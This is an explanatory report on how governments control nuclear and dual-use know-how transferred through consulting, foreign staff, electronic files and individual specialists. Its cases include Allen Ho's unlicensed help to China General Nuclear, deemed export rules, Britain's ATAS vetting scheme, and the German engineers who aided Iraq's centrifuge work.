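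A grand jury in Tennessee indicted Ho and CGN in April 2016. One of his recruits, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, had already pleaded guilty. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing nuclear material abroad without authorisation, and a judge sentenced him that August to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The work concerned civilian reactors, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that it had helped anyone build a weapon.

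The case shows that the law can punish unlicensed advice, but also that such advice can continue for almost two decades. The department checks compliance mainly by reading exporters' reports, and someone who has never applied for authorisation doesn't send any. NNSA officials told GAO that they analysed in depth fewer than a tenth of the reports they received, with only two people working full time on Part 810. GAO also learned that the department had never revoked an authorisation or referred a suspected violation to prosecutors.

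The government has since strengthened enforcement. The department now asks companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them, and in 2023 it added civil penalties to the regulation. In 2025 the maximum was $127,973 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a month of unlicensed consulting could cost a firm about $3.8 million. Deliberate violations can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

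In October 2018 the department also announced that it would normally refuse new applications involving CGN. The next year the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology. Both measures limited future transfers, but Ho's recruits had already shared technical knowledge with CGN.

### Authorisations for Saudi Arabia and India

By early 2019 the Energy Department had granted seven specific authorisations for companies to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, which had no 123 agreement with the United States. They let American companies discuss a planned power reactor while the two governments were still arguing over whether Saudi Arabia would give up enrichment. None covered enrichment technology.

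The public can normally see an authorisation about 30 days after the secretary signs it. The companies asked the department to keep the Saudi ones confidential, which the regulation allows if publication would seriously harm an applicant's competitive position. Congress learned the details only after members pressed for them. In June 2019 Senator Tim Kaine revealed that the department had granted two of the seven authorisations after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, one of them 16 days after the killing.

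The secrecy may have protected commercial secrets, but the recipient country and the date of an approval are rarely among them. It also kept legislators from debating the transfers while they could still influence them. The Nuclear Energy Institute praised the department for handling the Saudi applications unusually quickly, which suggests that the wait depends on official priorities as well as technical difficulty.

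India has had a 123 agreement since 2008 but has remained off the general list. In March 2025 the department allowed Holtec, an American reactor company, to transfer unclassified technology for its small reactor to its Indian subsidiary and two Indian engineering firms, Tata Consulting Engineers and Larsen & Toubro. India promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and the recipients may not pass it on without American consent.

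Holtec had also wanted to include India's state nuclear operator, a state power company and the nuclear safety regulator. The department left them out because the Indian government had not given the necessary assurances. At the time, Indian law let only state-controlled companies run nuclear power plants, so Holtec could share its design with firms that might make the parts but not with the likely operator. Holtec could ask the department to add the three organisations once India gave the assurances. The case shows that a government can decide which of its own organisations get the technology by giving or withholding assurances.

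### Westinghouse and its Korean rival

A company can also use export rules against a competitor. In October 2022 the American reactor maker Westinghouse sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) and its parent company in Washington. KHNP was trying to sell its APR1400 reactor to Poland and the Czech Republic. Westinghouse said the reactor contained American technology that a company Westinghouse later absorbed had licensed to South Korea decades earlier, so KHNP could not export it without complying with Part 810. KHNP replied that it had developed the reactor itself.

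Both customers were on the general list, so if Westinghouse was right, the law mainly required a report. KHNP sent one to the Energy Department for the Czech project, but the department returned it in January 2023, saying that such a report had to come from an American company. KHNP therefore needed Westinghouse, a competitor that was suing it, to help with the filing.

A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in September 2023, holding that only the government, through the attorney general, can sue to enforce this part of the Atomic Energy Act. The judge did not decide who owned the technology. Westinghouse appealed, and the dispute continued to create uncertainty for KHNP's bids until the companies settled in January 2025. They kept the terms secret, but South Korean newspapers later reported that for each reactor it exports over the next 50 years, KHNP must buy about $650 million in goods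 and services from Westinghouse and pay $175 million in licence fees.

Westinghouse may have had a good claim to its intellectual property. But a Czech power reactor under full safeguards posed little proliferation risk, and the US government had already put the Czech Republic on its list of destinations for which exports need no advance approval.

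## Screening foreign students, employees and visiting scientists

Controlled knowledge can leave a country when a foreign student or employee learns it and goes home. The United States treats teaching it to a foreigner as an export, so a company may need a licence to explain a coolant pump to one of its foreign employees. Britain checks many foreign students and researchers before they get visas. Both systems came decades after the first big programmes to teach nuclear science to foreigners, which were designed to attract students.

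### Training under Atoms for Peace

In March 1955 the US government opened a school of nuclear science for foreign students at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Between then and 1974, when India tested its nuclear explosive, American nuclear facilities took in about 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers. Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation of A.Q. Khan) trained at Argonne in the 1950s and ran Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991, while it worked on a weapon design. In the mid-1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught several dozen engineers for the shah of Iran, and some of them later worked in the Islamic Republic's nuclear programme.

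These careers show that civilian training can produce people who later work on weapons, but not how much time the training saved, because the same countries were also getting reactors and other help. India, for example, made the plutonium for its test in a reactor from Canada.

Screening would probably have stopped few of these students. Munir Khan, for example, trained in the 1950s, about fifteen years before Pakistan began its weapons programme, so there was no programme to link him to.

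### What counts as a deemed export

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export". Under the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a release occurs when a foreigner learns the technology by inspecting an item, or when someone conveys it to them in speech or writing. If a visitor walks past a machine without learning anything controlled, no release has occurred. The rules also cover source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the compiled form that a computer runs.

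An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national in the United States if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or refugees. For everyone else, the Commerce Department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Iranian who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. When someone's status is unclear, officials look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

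American arms export rules are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship.

Universities rely mostly on the exemption for fundamental research, which is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A foreign student can take part in such research and learn its results without a licence. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled technology that someone brings into the project. If a company lends the laboratory a confidential manual for a controlled machine, the professor may need a licence to show it to the student, even if the university will publish all its findings.

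A sponsor may check a draft for its own secrets, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the exemption. If the researchers let the sponsor block publication for other reasons, they lose the exemption until the restriction ends. The Commerce rules also let a scientist send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign editor if she intends it for publication. The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines do not settle whether this is allowed.

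### How the Energy Department's version differs

The Energy Department applies its own deemed export rule to the reactor and fuel-cycle technology covered by Part 810.

| | Commerce | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical technology | Machine tools, turbines | Reactor cores, enrichment, reprocessing |
| Nationality | Latest citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship and permanent residency |
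| US permanent residents and refugees | Exempt | Exempt |
| Average wait | 62 days (all licences, 2025) | Nine months (all approved applications, fiscal 2020) |

The Commerce figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers about 30,500 applications, most of them for ordinary exports.

In its 2015 Federal Register notice, the Energy Department refused companies' request to adopt the Commerce Department's test of nationality, saying that decisions about nationality depended on the facts of each case.

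The department is also more cautious about research. Its definition of fundamental research includes applied research that scientists ordinarily publish. But in the same notice it told universities that it would not give applied research a general authorisation, because the results might be useful for a particular reactor, so a professor whose project seems to fit the definition may still want to ask the department first.

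### A foreign engineer joins a reactor firm

Suppose an American firm that designs power reactors hires an Indian citizen who is a permanent resident of Canada. The firm must certify on her work visa petition whether it needs a licence to share technology with her. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes this step.

A firm may employ an Indian citizen whom the Commerce Department's rules treat as Canadian. If she works on turbines, those rules apply and the firm probably needs no licence. If she works on the main coolant pumps, the Energy Department's rule applies. Because she is an Indian citizen and India is not on that department's list of generally authorised countries, the firm must apply for a specific authorisation.

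The application describes the technology and the firm's plan for controlling it. It also lists the foreign employee's citizenship, education, full work history, every country where she has lived for more than six months, and any known ties to others in the nuclear business. She signs a promise never to use the technology for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after she leaves the firm.

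The Energy Department says it controls technology and companies may hire whomever they choose. A firm can therefore employ a foreign national immediately, but must keep her away from controlled pump technology until the department answers its request, which can take most of a year. The reactor company AREVA warned the department that jobs requiring critical skills might go unfilled.

A foreign employee would have an easier time at a working nuclear power plant than at a design firm. The Department of Energy gives a general authorisation to foreign employees whom the plant has cleared for unescorted access under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. That clearance involves a psychological interview, drug tests and a check of past jobs. The employee also signs a confidentiality agreement, and the employer reports her to the department. According to LexBlog, some plants may report even foreign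 contractors who never see controlled technology, as a precaution. If the employee moves to a design firm, the authorisation doesn't carry over, because the department wants to know why her plant clearance ended.

The firm has to check again if she changes projects. Berkeley Lab's *Hiring Foreign National Laboratory Staff and Interns* gives the same warning about existing research staff. The firm would need a specific authorisation to give her access to enrichment technology, even if she were French or Japanese. CustomsMobile's *Activities requiring specific authorization* confirms this as of early 2026.

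All of this ends if she becomes a U.S. permanent resident, though Indian citizens often wait more than ten years for that status.

### Britain's checks before the visa

British export controls do not depend on nationality. A professor in Manchester can teach a foreign student about controlled technology without a licence, unless the professor knows, or the government has warned, that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

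Britain relies instead on the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office started in 2007. A foreigner who wants to take a listed postgraduate course must get a certificate before applying for a visa. Officials look for links to weapons programmes. The certificate covers only that course, and the university may not enrol the student without it. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers.

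Nationality still matters, because citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt.

*The Guardian* reported in 2023 that ATAS had turned down 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. Over that period the scheme expanded to cover researchers and, from 2020, technology for advanced conventional weapons, so the rise doesn't prove that officials became stricter with similar applicants.

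ATAS screens people who come to Britain but does not cover what British scientists share with partners abroad. *Examining intangible controls Part 2* (Stewart, 2016) examined joint research between British universities and Indian nuclear centres that also work on India's weapons. Officials reviewed the projects closely and decided that none needed a licence, mostly because the results were too general to count as technology for a controlled item. Stewart would have controlled six of them, including work on fuel cladding and reactor steels. He wanted to keep the IAEA informed about nuclear research, since licence records can help inspectors check what a country has declared.

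He also pointed out that the officials who license exports often have no say over visas. A government can therefore bar a company from sending a drawing to a foreign institute while admitting one of the institute's engineers to study the same subject.

### Japan's test of foreign ties

Japan used to treat foreigners as residents once they had been in the country for six months or had started work there. A university could then share controlled technology with them as freely as with Japanese colleagues.

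Since May 2022, Japan may require a licence to share controlled technology with residents under strong foreign influence, whatever their nationality. This includes people who work under contract for a foreign government or company, get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The rule could cover a Japanese professor with a large Chinese government grant, but would not cover a Chinese colleague with no such ties.

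This is closer to the real concern than a passport check, but employers rely heavily on what people tell them, and someone taking secret instructions is unlikely to disclose them.

### The UN clauses and the Dutch ban

In Resolution 1737 of 2006, the UN Security Council called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons. The clause covers teaching on a state's territory and teaching by its citizens abroad. It lapsed in 2016 and returned with the other UN sanctions in 2025.

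The Council used similar words about North Koreans in 2009 and made the duty binding in 2016 with Resolution 2270, which named subjects such as advanced physics, nuclear engineering and aerospace engineering. A later resolution added materials science and several kinds of engineering. In 2016 the UN's experts on North Korea reported that even a UN-affiliated space school in India had been training North Koreans.

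The Netherlands, where A.Q. Khan had passed a simple vetting check in 1972, applied the Iranian clause strictly. In 2008 it barred Iranian nationals, including those who were also Dutch, from certain master's programmes and nuclear sites unless they got an exemption.

A group of those affected by the Dutch ban on Iranians' access to sensitive nuclear knowledge sued. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2010 that the ban was unlawful discrimination, an appeals court agreed in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2012. The judges accepted that the government had to keep sensitive knowledge from Iran's nuclear programme, but found that the UN resolution let states choose how to do this and that the government had not justified restricting every Iranian. The rulings still allow checks on individuals, such as those the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) makes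 for the nationalities it covers.

### What auditors found

Commerce has approved nearly all deemed export applications. In fiscal 2001 it approved 822 and rejected three, GAO reported in 2002, and almost three quarters of the approvals were for Chinese citizens. The rule can still restrict transfers, since a licence can limit what a person may see, and an employer may not apply for someone it expects Commerce to refuse. But GAO found that Commerce did little to check whether employers kept to the limits in their licences.

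It also found a gap in how Commerce looked for employers who had never applied for licenses. Commerce screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and picked out 160 cases to investigate, but it didn't screen foreigners already in the country who changed their visa status, such as students taking their first jobs.

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general objected to relying on nationality alone, because an engineer born in Iran could avoid the rule by becoming Canadian, and recommended considering country of birth as well. This would have treated people who left Iran as small children the same as people who had left recently. Universities and companies protested, and Commerce dropped the idea in 2006.

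A later audit looked at Chinese nationals who work with chip technology. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a deemed export licence to share some controlled computing and chip-making technology with them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says*, officials feared licensing would harm American innovation and thought companies had good reason to guard their own secrets. The inspector general accepted the exemption but complained that Commerce had no programme to check whether the companies' safeguards worked.

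Screening is a different problem at universities because one department may do both open and restricted work. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office examined nine universities and found gaps in how they assessed risks, trained staff and audited themselves. It also found that government guidance didn't adequately address questions that arise at universities, such as when research counts as fundamental.

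John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 under the US arms export law after letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone project, although much of his other research on the same kind of device was open.

### Visitors to the weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories also do a lot of unclassified science with foreigners. GAO reported in 1997 that visits by people from countries the government considered sensitive had more than tripled in about a decade. Two of the three laboratories had obtained background checks on only about 5 percent of these visitors.

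In fiscal 2023 the Energy Department's laboratories gave about 40,000 foreigners access to their sites, information or technology, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. More than 8,000 of them were Chinese or Russian. Many worked at laboratories that have nothing to do with weapons, so these figures are a poor measure of the risk to weapon designs.

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) describes a ban by Congress that took effect in April 2025. Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia, the weapons factories or sites that support naval reactors, except for areas open to the public. The energy secretary or the head of the nuclear security agency can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security.

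Other foreigners, and visitors to other laboratories, are still reviewed individually. Visitors from sensitive countries usually need a search of government records before they start, and the department advises laboratories to request it 45 days ahead. The search is valid for two years. Each visitor's host must know the subject well enough to understand what the visitor is doing. A citizen of a sensitive country may not directly supervise an employee with a security clearance unless a senior official approves.

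The ban makes the most sense at the weapons laboratories, because even a casual conversation there could reveal something about proven designs or test data. The laboratories do lose some useful contact with Chinese and Russian scientists. The ban also covers people from other countries who act as agents of the four governments, but the laboratories can keep them out only if they know about the connection.

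### Passports and loyalty

Screening by nationality misses some of the most important cases. Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen when he gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb design, and Allen Ho, who recruited experts for a Chinese nuclear company, was a US citizen.

The same rules burden many people who pose no threat. Engineers from Singapore needed a specific authorisation to work on American reactor technology until November 2025, when the Energy Department put Singapore on its general list. Thai engineers needed one until 2026. In both cases the requirement ended because the country's status changed, not because anything about the engineers had changed.

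Defenders of the rules reply that officials can check a person's nationality but not their loyalty. A government can also put pressure on its citizens abroad through their relatives, scholarships or jobs at home. Nationality can therefore be a fair reason to look more closely at someone, and Commerce's approval rate suggests that a closer look seldom ends in a refusal.

That reply works better for governments than for employers, who can avoid the paperwork by hiring someone else. American law forbids employers to turn away permanent residents and refugees on these grounds, but the rules are easy to get wrong. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against such workers by combining export checks with hiring checks.

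Nobody knows how many scientists the rules drive away. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers who answered around the end of a Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage that had led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The survey is good evidence of fear, but it can't show how much of that fear came from export rules.

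The Commerce Department already lets companies outside the United States use a test that depends less on nationality. A British firm with permission to hold American technology, for example, can share it with a regular employee from a third country if it screens the employee for substantive contacts with certain countries, has the employee sign a confidentiality agreement and keeps records. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but substantive contacts with those countries count as a risk unless the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise.

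American employers could do the same for ordinary reactor technology, which many countries sell. Doing so would be harder to defend for enrichment, where one well-placed employee can save another country years of work and a firm may not discover an employee's hidden ties until that person has left.

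## Controlling and detecting electronic transfers

An employee screened and approved to work with controlled technology can still email a drawing abroad or open it on a laptop in a foreign hotel, and customs officers do not see either act. Governments have had to decide when a file counts as exported and find ways to detect such exports.

### When a file has been exported

A law could treat a file as exported when someone sends it, when it reaches a computer abroad, or when a person abroad can read it. When a company emails a file to a foreign customer, all three happen within seconds. They may not happen together when the company rents cloud storage, because the servers can be in several countries and it is possible that nobody there will ever open the file.

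In the UK, whether an electronic transfer needs an export licence depends on where the people receiving it are. Under the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a company may upload a controlled drawing to a server anywhere without a licence, as long as only people in the UK open it. The company needs a licence before it gives someone abroad access. This applies even if the drawing is encrypted, so sending an encrypted drawing to a customer in Brazil requires the same licence as sending a readable one.

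Canada considers how likely it is that someone abroad could examine the file. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters no 1159* sets the threshold at a "reasonable possibility", which is more than a remote chance but can be less than 50%. Strong encryption usually keeps the chance below that threshold if nobody abroad has the key. If a foreign administrator has the key, the company generally needs a permit, even if the administrator never looks at the file.

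The United States treats sending technology out of the country as an export, but exempts some encrypted files. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the file to be unclassified and encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, using a federal standard or an equally effective method. The owner must not deliberately store it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, but a file that only passes through such a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there. Federal regulations contain a similar exemption for military technical data.

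Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers emailing controlled technology abroad, and also putting it on a computer where someone abroad can open it.

An exemption in one law may not apply under another. An American company with a reactor drawing cannot rely on the Commerce Department's encryption exemption alone, because the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus* lists nuclear assistance under the department's Part 810 rules. The Canadian notice likewise does not apply to Canada's separate nuclear safety law.

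### One drawing on a foreign server

Suppose a company stores an encrypted drawing for a controlled machine tool on a server in Brazil, and one of its engineers opens the drawing during a business trip to India.

| | British company | Canadian company | American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the drawing in Brazil, for use only at home | No licence | Usually no permit | No licence if the encryption qualifies |
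| Gives a Brazilian administrator the key | Licence | Permit | Licence if the drawing needs one for Brazil |
| Engineer opens the drawing in India | Licence | Permit | Licence or exception if the drawing needs one for India |

Under the British rules, the engineer has transferred the drawing to India even if she showed it to nobody, just as she would have by carrying a paper copy there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires the same authorisation for a traveller to unlock a file abroad as for someone else to send it to her there. An exception for travelling employees often covers this if they keep the file secure. Under the Canadian rules, the engineer may travel with a password that would open the drawing, but she needs a permit before using it.

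The rules differ more if she takes an encrypted copy on her laptop and never opens it. A British company would need a licence, but an American one could use the encryption exemption. The American and Canadian rules therefore give companies a stronger legal reason to encrypt their files. The British rule is simpler because nobody has to judge whether the encryption is good enough.

None of these rules deals fully with theft. Stewart asked in 2016 who would be liable if a stranger broke into a poorly protected server. He pointed out that treating the stolen data as public, and therefore no longer controlled, would give companies less reason to protect it. He thought companies should have to meet a minimum standard of security, much as they already do for customers' personal data. Canada's test covers some of these cases, since a company that stores a drawing abroad with weak protection may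 have made an illegal transfer before anyone steals it. But the test does not cover a badly protected server in Toronto unless someone abroad can access it.

### What takes the place of customs inspection

An emailed drawing has no customs declaration for an officer to check, and encryption may make it unreadable in transit. Even an agency that could read all of a company's email would have to know which of the company's thousands of drawings were controlled. Governments therefore require companies to identify their controlled files, limit access to them and keep records that officials can audit.

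The UK government audits companies that use licences to transfer technology. Inspectors ask for a description of the technology and its entry on the control list. They also ask who sent it, who received it and where, and when the transfer took place. A company must also cut off foreign access when a licence expires.

Controlling electronic transfers can be difficult even for a careful company because computers often move files without anyone deciding to send them. An email system may forward a drawing to a colleague abroad while the intended recipient is on holiday, or divert an attachment to a foreign technician who checks for viruses. Staff at a foreign help desk may see a drawing on an employee's screen. Before a video call that will include controlled material, the company has to find out where each participant will be.

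Access logs can help a company reconstruct what happened. In November 2009 the Georgia Institute of Technology accidentally put material from a restricted course on a public server. The course covered infrared technology for aiming weapons. An instructor had wanted a DVD of his lectures for his successor, but the media staff had trouble making one and uploaded the files instead. He noticed the mistake 15 days later.

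By then people in 36 countries had viewed the material 676 times. The server log showed that all 16 views of the video came from the United States, but some of the 660 views of the slides came from China, Iran and Pakistan. Investigators traced most of the internet addresses in the Americas, Western Europe and Australia. They had much less success in China and Iran, where governments often register large blocks of addresses that can't be linked to individual users. The log was therefore least useful for the countries that worried officials most, and it couldn't show what people did with their copies.

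A company's records can also confirm a theft without having prevented it. Yu Long, an engineer at an American defence contractor, took the required export control training and signed promises to protect controlled information. He still printed sensitive documents, and he kept a company hard drive after he left. The company's computer records later showed that he had printed documents found in his luggage, but apparently nobody had acted on those records while he worked there.

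Audits can also miss people who never apply for a licence, as Allen Ho never did.

### How known cases came to light

The Georgia Tech and Long cases both come from a collection of 14 by researchers at King's College London. Scott, Peel and colleagues (2020), in *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers from Universities and Research Institutes*, describe ordinary research collaborations as well as crimes. Some of the cases also involved physical goods. Sorting them by what first brought them to official or public attention gives this count:

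| How the case surfaced | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 2 | Norwegian fuel tests; British research with a Chinese aerospace institute |
| UN experts on North Korea | 2 | Students in India; researchers in Italy and Romania |
| Border searches | 2 | John Reece Roth; Yu Long |
| Security service or undercover investigation | 2 | Hypersonic research in Norway; a military sensor bound for China |
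| Licensing or pre-publication review | 2 | UK–India nuclear research; Dutch bird flu research |
| The institution's own staff | 1 | Georgia Tech |
| Not stated | 3 | Equipment for Pakistan; microwave systems for Iran; chips for China |

Some cases could go in more than one row. Roth's university, for example, also reported him to the government.

As far as the published accounts show, nobody discovered any of these transfers by monitoring electronic traffic. Long emailed a document marked as export-controlled to a Chinese institute while he was applying for a job there, but the first recorded official check on him was a search of his bags at a New York airport in August 2014. Customs agents copied papers from Roth's luggage when he returned from China in 2006. The FBI seized his computer only after that search, and found on it a draft paper that a student had emailed to him in China through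 a Chinese professor.

The Norwegian fuel tests are the closest nuclear example. The Institute for Energy Technology made a small sample of reactor fuel to the Brazilian Navy's specifications, tested it in its own reactor and sent the results to Brazil electronically, so customs officers had no nuclear material to find. After press reports in 2013, the institute admitted that it had given controlled nuclear technology to five countries without licences. Its research director said clients had signed declarations about how they would use the results, but that he did not know whether they had complied. Stewart had found no control list that covered the Brazilian work, but Scott and colleagues believe that sending the results required a licence.

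Officials can also learn about a transfer from what researchers publish. Norway's security service reportedly became suspicious of a Chinese doctoral student and his Iranian-German supervisor because of articles they wrote together on controlling hypersonic vehicles. Norway expelled both men in 2015. A court overturned the expulsions, but the government later won its appeal in the supervisor's case.

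Review before publication is more useful because it can still stop the release. When the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier submitted work on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the journal *Science* asked an American biosecurity board to review it. He later got a Dutch export licence but insisted that he didn't need one. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt as basic research. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 because Fouchier had already used the licence, which left the question open.

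The 14 cases are a biased sample of electronic transfers because researchers can only collect cases that somebody discovered and made public. Border searches account for two cases partly because Roth and Long carried papers or devices through airports. If someone only sends encrypted messages to a willing recipient, there may be nothing for a customs officer to find and nobody with a reason to complain. The count can't show how many transfers go undetected or which detection method works best.

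### The Khan network's files

In September 2008 the IAEA told its board that much of the sensitive information in A.Q. Khan's smuggling network was in electronic form, including information on enrichment and weapon design. Swiss investigators had found such files held by the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for the network.

The Swiss government decided in November 2007 to destroy the Tinner files, partly to keep the weapon designs from spreading. About a year later, officials found more copies in the federal prosecutors' archive. The government had lost track of copies in its own offices, so it could hardly be sure about those that smugglers had made in several countries.

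Investigators can show that a file was on a particular computer, and sometimes that someone copied it to another device, but they cannot prove that nobody made another copy. A former member of the network could have kept one on a drive that was never connected to the seized computers. Inspectors can still use recovered files to learn what other buyers may have received.

A leaked file may also remain under legal control. British guidance does not treat information as public if posting it broke a statutory ban, as with classified material, which makes it stricter than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for public information. Prosecutors can therefore act against people who pass the file on, but this does nothing about copies already abroad.

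### What 3D printing has changed

A file becomes more dangerous if a machine can turn it into a finished part without a skilled machinist. In 2016 Stewart argued that 3D printing was increasingly removing the need for tacit knowledge in production, though he did not expect the need for skill to disappear. An operator who loaded a digital build file and the right material might need much less skill than someone using traditional tools, and a supplier could send the file instead of shipping the part.

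His first argument has held up best for small firearms. The printed handgun that made headlines in 2013 was crude and plastic, but hobbyists have since published designs for semi-automatic guns, and resistance fighters in Myanmar have used them. American rules reflect this danger. Posting unclassified technology online normally frees it from Commerce Department controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security still controls gun-making files that are ready to load into a printer or machine tool.

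A centrifuge tolerates much smaller flaws than a simple gun because it has to spin very fast for long periods, and a small flaw can destroy it. Manufacturers now print metal parts for aircraft and rocket engines, so the process can meet demanding standards, but engineers still have to choose the settings, finish the parts and find hidden defects. By late 2026 there was no well-documented public case of a state using printed parts to get around controls on centrifuges.

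The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a file can replace the shipment of a part than the claim that it can replace the people who know how to make one. A state that obtained a build file for a centrifuge part would still need the right metal powder, someone who could tell whether the finished part was safe to spin, and a suitable printer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department added some metal 3D printers to its control list.

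## Keeping weapons specialists from selling their skills

A specialist can avoid the controls on electronic files by advising the customer in person. In February 1979 American officials visiting The Hague asked whether Dutch rules could stop an engineering consultant from working on a project known to be a sensitive nuclear plant. The Ministry of Economic Affairs replied that it could act only if its classification guides covered the advice or if a firm from the Dutch centrifuge programme was involved, according to the U.S. Department of State's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979). An independent engineer with unclassified experience could therefore advise almost anyone.

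At the same meeting, Robert Gallucci, a State Department analyst, said Pakistan seemed to have the technology for a centrifuge plant but might struggle to innovate or to cope with interruptions in foreign supplies. A good consultant could help with both. Many governments now require a license for some advice of this kind, but they rarely find out when an adviser doesn't apply for one.

### Three German engineers in Iraq

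Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, inefficient design from open American publications. By early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines. Over the next two years it got help from three men who had worked for MAN New Technology, a Munich firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how Iraq recruited them, drawing on trial testimony and interviews with the Germans and Iraqis involved.

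Walter Busse had run production of steel centrifuge rotors at MAN before he retired and became a consultant. One client was H+H Metalform, a German machine maker that Iraq half owned. In spring 1988, Iraqi officials in Baghdad showed him about 120 drawings. He and H+H's co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, explained how to make the parts, what machines to buy and which companies sold them. Busse also recommended his former colleague Bruno Stemmler.

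Stemmler, a physical chemist, still worked at MAN but had resented the firm since losing his job as a laboratory head in 1972. In August 1988 he flew to Baghdad with a stack of documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick, including classified designs for early Urenco centrifuges. When Hinze asked whether this was dangerous, Stemmler replied that the documents were his own know-how. The Iraqis often questioned him alone because they thought he might say less in front of colleagues. They also took him to their secret development centre at Rashdiya, where he fixed a vacuum fault that had been delaying their tests.

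Karl Heinz Schaab, a technician who had left MAN in 1982, ran a small firm that made carbon-fibre parts. Iraq first ordered armour for cars from him, which gave both sides a cover story. He then made 38 carbon-fibre rotors and test equipment. In April 1990 he spent three evenings in Baghdad assembling and testing a rotor with the Iraqis. In autumn 1989 he had also sold them drawings of an advanced Urenco centrifuge for 100,000 Deutschmarks, which Stemmler had left for him in a locker at a Vienna railway station.

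In an account published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Schaab said he had believed Stemmler would run a teaching laboratory at the University of Baghdad, and admitted that this was naive. But he knew the work concerned centrifuges. He declared one shipment to customs as a list of separate parts that, he said, only an insider could have recognised.

### How much the engineers helped

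Senior Iraqis said Stemmler's documents were his most important contribution, which supports guarding papers as well as people. They could use the documents partly because they had already built a simpler machine. Without that experience, they said, the new designs might have looked strange. They could also ask Stemmler about anything they didn't understand, and even his wrong answers helped them think through problems.

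Schaab thought Iraq had well-educated senior scientists but lacked the technicians who could turn a design into a series of machining steps. He could do that himself, so he was still useful to Iraq after it had the drawings. His lawyer, Michael Rietz, later said that the German companies' know-how let Iraq save on research and development (Institute for Science and International Security's *German companies deliveries to areas of tension*). Rietz's statement is somewhat credible because a defence lawyer has little reason to exaggerate the harm.

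By the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, Iraq had tested single centrifuges for many months but had not used them to enrich a significant amount of uranium. It was building a factory to make at least 1,000 centrifuges a year. Inspectors believed the team was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence. exportcontrols.info estimates that, if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had plants by the mid-1990s that could make enough material for several weapons a year.

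That estimate may be too generous to Iraq. The factory was far behind schedule, and H+H struggled to make steel rotors. In April 1990 Schaab watched a test fail because the Iraqis had built their vacuum equipment badly. With the three Germans' help, Iraq went from a poor design to testing a much better one in about two years, but it still depended on foreign firms for rotors and other parts.

### How the help came to light

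Colleagues at MAN were the first to notice what Stemmler and Busse were doing. In September 1988 Stemmler asked one of them for documents or rejected parts and said they were for Iraq or Iran. The man refused and suggested they forget the meeting. By January 1989 a supervisor had told an employee that Busse and Stemmler were copying the centrifuge for an Arab country, according to exportcontrols.info.

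In July 1989 German police detained Busse, Stemmler and Hinze, questioned them for a day and let them go. Hinze said the investigators mainly wanted to know whether the men had filed their export applications properly. All three continued to help Iraq, and Schaab did most of his work after the detentions.

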